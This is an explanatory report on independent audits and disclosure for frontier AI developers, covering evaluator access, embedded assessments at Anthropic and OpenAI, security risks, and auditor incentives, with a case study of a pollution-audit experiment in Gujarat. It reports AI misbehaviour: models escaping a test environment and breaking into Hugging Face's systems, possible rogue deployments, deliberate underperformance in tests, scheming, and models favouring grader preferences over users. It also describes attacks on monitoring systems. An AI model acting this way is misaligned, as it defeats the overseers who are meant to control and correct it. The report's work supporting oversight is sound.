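# Public disclosure and independent audits of AI developers

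## What auditing and publishing mean for an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer medical and legal questions, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Each developer tests its own models for danger, decides how much protection is enough, and largely chooses what to tell the public about both. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. In an audit-and-publish arrangement, the auditor's findings go to the public as well as to the developer, in the hope that publication will improve the developer's conduct.

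Other industries have long used outside examiners. Accountants check company accounts, and independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners. The battery example comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher interviewed in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). The practice is new in AI. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

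Few organisations can do this work at present. METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, studies AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, whose assessments are listed in its *Scheming research*, tests models for strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Transluce investigates how AI agents behave and reviews developers' own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before their release. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that works out how auditing should function and campaigns for it. Brundage, its co-founder, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it does not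 intend to conduct audits itself, apart from pilot projects.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public encounters a frontier developer's work as a finished product, through a chat window or a programming interface, but most of what affects safety happens earlier or elsewhere.

During training, a company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught a recent AI agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants deeper access itself, but that interest does not make the point about timing any less valid.

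Staff also use models that the company has not released, sometimes with wider permissions than any customer gets. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models to assess whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. Nobody could have reached that judgement by testing a public chatbot, because it depended on what the internal models could do and how the companies monitored them.

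Safety tests are hard to judge from outside even when a developer publishes the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public accounts rarely give the exact conditions of a test or let readers tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Security is just as hard to judge. A company may protect its public product well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

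Before a release, safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early so that the company can keep to its timetable. Only the company's records and the people who took part in the decision can show whether that happened in a given case.

### Four kinds of scrutiny

People use "audit" loosely for several different activities, and the differences decide how much a reader can learn from each.

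The most common form of disclosure is by the developer itself. Most developers publish a system card with a new model, which describes its abilities and the tests it went through. Many have a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue how dangerous their models are and explain how they manage the danger. The company has full access to the facts, and it decides how to present them and when. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Google had promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new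 public models, though some argue that the promise did not require the report to appear on the same day as the model.

Outside testing of a public product needs no special arrangement with the developer. A researcher with an ordinary account can send the model inputs and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. The researcher has no obligations to the company and can publish whatever he or she likes. At the end of 2025, most third-party evaluators had no more access than this, according to Brundage and colleagues. But such testing covers only the public product, and the same company may also run research models, previews for partners, and versions with fewer guardrails for particular customers. It may also change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test, so that the tested system no longer exists.

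In a contracted review, the developer gives a chosen outsider access that the public lacks, on terms the two negotiate. OpenAI has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. The tests for GPT-5 included deception, long autonomous tasks, offensive hacking and planning laboratory experiments. The outsider may also review documents. METR's *Updates* list five published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. Some evaluators now also embed staff inside the company. The value of these arrangements depends on the contract, which the public can rarely read.

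An audit assesses a developer against standards that it did not write for that audit. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The standards may be laws, industry practice or the company's own published policies, and they are still underdeveloped. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group to which AVERI belongs, has issued a first one, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard".

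The distinction between a review and an audit is blurry, even for the people who proposed it. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors wrote that auditing as they define it did not yet exist, but in the same paper they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

METR had earlier said, in a statement posted no later than May 2024, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, and that people should not regard its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. That work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to deploy. METR's access was also limited.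 OpenAI provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it launched, and did not let the testers fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), which can change how well it performs them. A developer can therefore truthfully write in a system card that outside experts tested a model, even if those experts had no right to publish a bad result.

The White House accord is loose in the same way. Press accounts refer to auditors, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by contracting for a review that follows no standard.

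### From access to response

Audit-and-publish works, if it works, through five steps that depend on one another: access, examination, report, publication and response.

The developer first gives the examiner access to models, documents, computer systems and staff. It can grant less access than it announced. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access under OpenAI's pilot scheme was much more restricted than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give.

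The examiner then runs new tests, repeats some of the developer's, reads records and interviews people. An examiner can be right about a well-behaved flagship model but miss a riskier one that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness".

The examiner then writes a report that gives conclusions and the reasons for them. Readers can overestimate how much the examiner verified if the report doesn't say what the examiner never saw or had to accept on the company's word.

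Publication makes some version of the report public. A developer may be able to cut parts of it or block its publication. In METR's 2026 exercise with four companies, each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

The last step is the response. The developer may correct a fault, change a practice or revise a claim, and customers, investors or officials may act on what they have read. The developer can also do nothing, and the matter then ends unless someone has the power or the motive to press it.

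One small case shows the whole sequence. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the chance of catastrophe if Anthropic's models automated research and development. It then updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version of the report. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differ, and committed to publishing again if further changes affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see METR's judgement both before and after its exchange with the company.

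The effect of publication is harder to establish. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers dealt with them before release without public involvement. An improvement after an outside examination is evidence that examination helps, but crediting publication requires showing that the developer would have done less if the findings had stayed private.

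### Is openness enough?

Some advocates of outside scrutiny hold that publication itself disciplines developers. Transformer argued in 2025 that, without binding regulation, transparency is the only viable check on what AI companies do. Legislators have since begun to act. Outside experts who can read about a company's tests may spot mistakes that even a well-meaning company makes. OpenAI's testing, for example, failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or excessively eager to please. Publication can also warn people of new dangers. If a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, people who work on biosecurity need to know before the model is on the market. Publication also makes misleading claims riskier for companies. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stresses that this demands little of companies, because nobody tells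 them what to do and they need only supply the information that shows whether they are telling the truth.

Supporters of this view want AI developers to publish much more than current system cards contain. They ask for test results detailed enough for an expert to check the conclusion, and for forecasts of coming risks with the planned countermeasures. They also want protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

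Brundage and colleagues reply that companies should publish more, but that public transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust. Many of the details that matter are rightly confidential. A full account of how a safeguard works would help people break it, and developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for that reason. Interpreting the details also takes expertise. They expect both difficulties to grow, because companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and future models may deliberately perform below their ability in tests, so that outputs alone reveal less. A company's own account is not enough, however detailed, because the company is judging the safety of a product it wants to launch. They propose that an independent expert examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

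Some of the best evidence that expert reading is needed comes from published disclosures. Transformer cites an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its tests of biological risk at all, but could not tell from them whether the o1-preview model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Someone would have had to go into the company and ask for a better test, because publishing more results of the same kind would not have helped.

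The argument for confidentiality needs closer scrutiny because it serves developers' interests. Anthropic gives much the same reason for bringing in evaluators, saying that some of what it knows could help malicious actors and some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The public has a reason to accept secrecy that avoids helping attackers, but commercial secrecy mainly benefits the company. Outsiders who cannot see the withheld material cannot tell which reason applies.

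The camps share some people and proposals. Transformer quotes Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that transparency "is the key to making AI go well". Ball is also one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, though co-authors do not necessarily agree with all of it. Transformer names third-party audits as one way to check that companies comply. Brundage and his colleagues want audit results published, in summary or redacted form if necessary, with the full text going to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

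Auditing and publishing differ in who evaluates the evidence. If the developer publishes the evidence, any competent reader can evaluate it and disagree with the conclusion, but if an auditor publishes a conclusion drawn from secret evidence, readers have to trust the auditor's independence and skill. Brundage and colleagues present the audit failures at the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

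## What auditors are allowed to see

How much readers can trust an auditor's conclusion also depends on what the developer let the auditor see. Each kind of access lets the auditor check only some of the developer's claims, and readers have to take the company's word for the rest.

### From the public product to the model's internals

A tester with an ordinary account can check claims about what customers get, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent or whether a known trick still gets past its filters. The account reveals much less about the underlying model. When the product refuses a request, the model may be unable to answer, or a filter may be blocking an answer it could give. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how many queries an account can send may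 also leave the tester with too few results for reliable statistics. A tester who has to wait for the public product also cannot warn the company before the release.

Some developers give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which does not refuse requests, or switch off the separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. This is still black-box access, but it lets evaluators properly test a claim such as "this model cannot give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon", because a failed answer is more likely to reflect a lack of ability. Evaluators can also estimate how much protection the safeguards add by asking the same questions with and without them. They still cannot be sure that the model tried, because a model that deliberately underperforms gives the same wrong answer as one that cannot do the task.

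Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers often see only a summary, but evaluators sometimes get the raw text, and all four companies in METR's exercise of early 2026 supplied it. A tester who reads it can often tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it didn't fully try, and may also find places where the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

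Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence to keep developing frontier AI safely. They concern "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the company's efforts to align or control it or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the company would detect the reasoning behind it. Nobody can test the last claim without reading raw reasoning. However, reasoning that shows no sign of subversion is weaker evidence than reasoning that does, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that influences its answer.

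White-box access also lets testers see the model's weights and internal calculations. They can measure how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to compute attacks on the safeguards, while black-box testers have to guess. They can also fine-tune the model to check whether an ability that seems absent is only dormant. Failing to find a dangerous ability with these techniques is stronger evidence that the model lacks it than failing to find it with prompts alone.

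In 2024, when audits of leading systems relied mainly on inputs and outputs, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access to mount stronger attacks, interpret models more fully and fine-tune them. They also called for "outside-the-box" access to the developer's methods, code, data, documentation and internal test results. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had begun to see models' reasoning and get somewhat more time, but that their access was still inconsistent, they often could not verify the information they received, and they had days rather than weeks to do their work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

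### Records, documents and people

Even with complete access to a finished model, an auditor cannot see how it came to behave as it does. To check that training did not reward subversion, an auditor needs the training data, the rules for scoring the model's attempts, the saved checkpoints and a record of what the company changed during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) went on, models could increasingly favour the preferences of the grader that scored them over users' instructions. A test of the last checkpoint might reveal that preference but not when it arose.

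If a developer says that its agents never tried to evade control inside the company, the only direct evidence is the logs of what those agents did and the systems meant to flag bad behaviour. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one in which outsiders work with access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

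Access to a developer's offices is not enough on its own. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

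Internal documents let an auditor compare a company's public statements with its internal records. The auditor can see whether a system card left out a bad result, or whether staff followed the safety framework in a particular decision. An outsider without the documents will not notice an omission. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used existing internal materials without redactions, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents have an advantage as evidence because nobody wrote them for the auditor. But if the company picks which documents to hand over, the auditor may never learn that a more awkward one exists.

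Auditors can learn things from interviews that nobody wrote down. They can ask whether staff follow a written procedure, who can overrule a safety objection, and which test the staff distrust. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Employees may still hold back if their employer chose the interviewees or will learn what was said.

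Internal messages, such as those on Slack, record what employees told one another at the time, before they knew what an auditor would ask. They are probably the best evidence for checking a claim that nobody pressed the safety team to finish early. Without them, the auditor has to rely on people's memories and more polished documents. They are also the hardest material to limit to the subject of an audit, because the same channels carry personal matters, legal advice and plans for unrelated products.

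### Three levels for the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. It allows for access that meets "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each of these phrases.

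| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

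Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. A tester can use those probabilities to measure how close the model came to a correct or dangerous answer, while a black-box tester would have to run the question many times and count the results. The information auditors receive ranges from almost nothing to details of training data, internal test results and safeguards. The proposal treats time as a separate aspect of access, from none before release to more than 20 working days, because evaluators need time to build their own tests, correct faults in them and run them again.

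The proposers matched the levels to the Code's phrases by their own reading, and they expect the standards to change. Under that reading, a company could meet the Code at the lowest level, with the kind of access that Casper, one of the proposal's co-authors, and others called insufficient in 2024. But the proposal suggests that level only for minor updates and low-risk models. All three levels concern testing a model. They do not settle whether an auditor may question staff or read their messages, which became the disputed points later in the year.

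### Two live arrangements

In September 2026, soon after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

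Under an arrangement it announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. It is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access than METR.

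OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Details of the terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's statements at length.

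| Arrangement | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people, continuing | Anthropic's risks in general | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with the company's own risk assessors |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff |
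| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar faults | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI: interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, with findings meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

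Anthropic models METR's access on an employee's, so METR's staff should be able to follow up a surprise without negotiating first. OpenAI instead sets a question and provides the access it thinks the question needs. Transluce can ask for more during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. A narrow scope can have advantages. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and studying one important run closely may settle more than looking briefly at everything. But if the company sets the scope, the auditor cannot find out what is just outside it.

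The rules on talking to employees differ more sharply. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo's evaluators must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation if any other employee approaches them, according to NPR. An employee therefore cannot raise a safety concern with them privately. Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

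Both companies provide workspace and equipment on their own premises and can have confidential information removed before publication. Readers may therefore see little of the evidence even when the auditor has deep access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees who lost their jobs at OpenAI in the autumn, made the sharpest criticism of the company's terms. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance, but he also knows what two outside evaluators needed when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, because he was their technical contact at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily and with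 credible partners. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true of particular tools, but it does not answer the complaint that Altman promised something broader, and that Anthropic had already granted something close to it a month earlier.

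By early December the dispute had moved to whether OpenAI was honouring even the narrower terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation of the *initial* access OpenAI had intended, and an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale judged in a memo that the access on offer was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

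Chen's reply has some basis in the plan, which divides Apollo's work into two stages and leaves room for access to grow. But in describing the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Examining one part of one model's training could at best support a conclusion about that part, not about whether OpenAI's models attempt subversion in internal use. The talks had not ended by 5 December. The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

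### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because a thief might steal from an evaluator anything the evaluator can study. Charnock and colleagues describe this and other risks of giving evaluators access. Someone who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learns how to defeat them. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, which is valuable to a competitor. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered model to help with a cyberattack.

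The fullest attempt to sort these dangers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. It lists seven: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. It rates the severity of each for six kinds of access, from simple queries up to training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings rest on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are informed judgements rather than a count of actual thefts. Google supported the project, and frontier developers took part in the workshops. Even so, Hurel and colleagues do not conclude that companies should keep evaluators out. They think that because the risks are poorly mapped,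 developers restrict access out of caution, and evaluators then lack the information they need.

Evaluators attract attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Later, someone systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. The incidents partly support the developers' worry, since a small nonprofit that kept several companies' secrets on its own computers would be an attractive target. But the incidents give little reason to stop its staff from reading those secrets on a developer's machine in the developer's office. Keeping evaluators away wouldn't make the secrets safe either, given the earlier thefts from frontier companies themselves.

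On-site work is the main remedy in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI arrangements. Charnock and colleagues argue that it allows stronger physical controls than remote testing, because the sensitive material can stay on the premises. But evaluators on site may overhear or glimpse things that have nothing to do with the audit. Developers can seat them away from unrelated work, supervise them, limit what they take away, and bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

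Vetting addresses the risk from the evaluators themselves. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer could also use this power to keep out an especially tenacious investigator. Requiring it to give a reason for each rejection would make that harder.

Tiers of confidentiality limit how much harm any single leak could cause. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving each person only the access the work requires, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that someone will eventually break in. Other industries use accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Some white-box tests can run through a controlled interface, so the evaluator gets the results without holding the weights. Secure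 enclaves, protected areas of a computer where parties can run an analysis without revealing their data to each other, may eventually allow more such tests. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still need to become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate.

These measures answer much of the case against giving auditors white-box access and internal documents. Such access would still take up staff time, though a designated liaison and a standard contract can reduce the amount. Charnock and colleagues also record a worry, which these measures do not address, that an embedded evaluator might uncover improprieties and expose the company to legal or reputational harm. A company should not be able to present this fear of being found out as a security concern. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer grant any request for further information unless it has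 a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason. The evaluator could then at least see whether a refusal protected the model or the company's reputation.

### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers will never work inside a frontier developer. Some don't need to, because certain developers, including the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek and Qwen, let anyone download their models' weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three 2025 assessments of such models that METR carried out without company involvement. A researcher with the weights can remove safeguards, fine-tune the model and inspect its calculations without asking permission. In that respect, an outsider can examine an open model more deeply than many contracted evaluators can examine a closed one. However, downloading the weights does not give researchers access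 to training records, internal documents or staff.

Testing the safety of a closed model involves trying to get round its safeguards, which companies' terms of service commonly forbid. If a researcher does this without a contract, the company may suspend their account or threaten to sue. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that some researchers were afraid to do this work or publish what they found. Several companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these inadequate, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

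They proposed that companies commit to two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension. Because a company's systems cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker, a trusted university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers, and anyone who lost an account could appeal.

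A safe harbour protects researchers without giving them more access. If the company alone decides what counts as good faith, it can withdraw that protection when a finding embarrasses it. The company's promise also does not bind public prosecutors.

Protection from reprisals also does not ensure that anyone acts on a finding. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group borrowed from software security, where outsiders have long reported bugs to companies under published rules. They called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports on. Sharing matters because a trick that defeats one company's model may work on others, which stay exposed if a researcher tells only one developer.

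## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike a researcher working without a contract, an auditor is usually chosen by the developer, and in many industries the audited firm also pays for the audit. This gives the auditor reasons to write a more favorable report than the evidence supports, even without a bribe.

### How the client influences the report

A firm that picks its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A reputation for leniency brings in clients, and an auditor who writes a damaging report may lose next year's contract. If the firm and the auditor both expect a favourable result, an auditor who skips the measurements can also charge less than one who takes them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) sets out this reasoning for pollution audits and points to similar behaviour in credit ratings. It cites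 a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged the companies and the other investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Personal ties can bias an auditor too. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They can favour the client without writing anything false, because an audit involves many choices with no single right answer, such as which test to run next or how to describe an ambiguous result.

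An AI evaluator who accepts no fee still needs access to the developer's models and records, and losing that access can end the work, just as losing a contract can. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it, often because they cannot sell them yet. Others may hope to work there later.

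The best-known failure of this kind is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron. The accounting firm also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act set up a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and set fines. It also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies went on paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues, who changed outside auditors' incentives in an experiment, wrote in 2013 that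 they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed those incentives.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and air, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams need a certificate from the regulator and have to renew it every two years. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose its certificate for false reports.

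Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

In 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to put half of the plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random within each region, under new rules. They then removed from both groups any plant that turned out not to need an audit, and followed the remaining 473 plants through two years of audits.

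| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

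The engineers who did the repeat readings, or back-checks, came from colleges that never audited plants of this class. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers put all the pollutants on a common scale and scored each auditor by the average gap between the two sets of readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Late that year the engineers also visited some plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked.

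Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less conspicuous than a very low reading. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the difference cannot be explained by more honest firms.

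The researchers also surveyed pollution in both groups about six months after the last audit visits, and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

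The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because the plants under the new rules received them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of higher fees by paying the auditor on the side. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still win business. Randomly assigning auditors would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. The researchers also found signs that the accuracy bonus helped independently, but that evidence does not come from randomisation.

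They warn that the result may not hold in other industries, and AI differs in important ways. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, and the reports went to a regulator that could have their electricity cut off. The experiment therefore tested honest reporting to a regulator with power over the plants, and provides little evidence about publication. The engineers could also catch a dishonest auditor by sampling the same wastewater, whereas AI evaluators often have to make judgements that are harder to check. METR wrote in November 2026 that much of the redacted evidence it saw on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

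### Who pays AI evaluators

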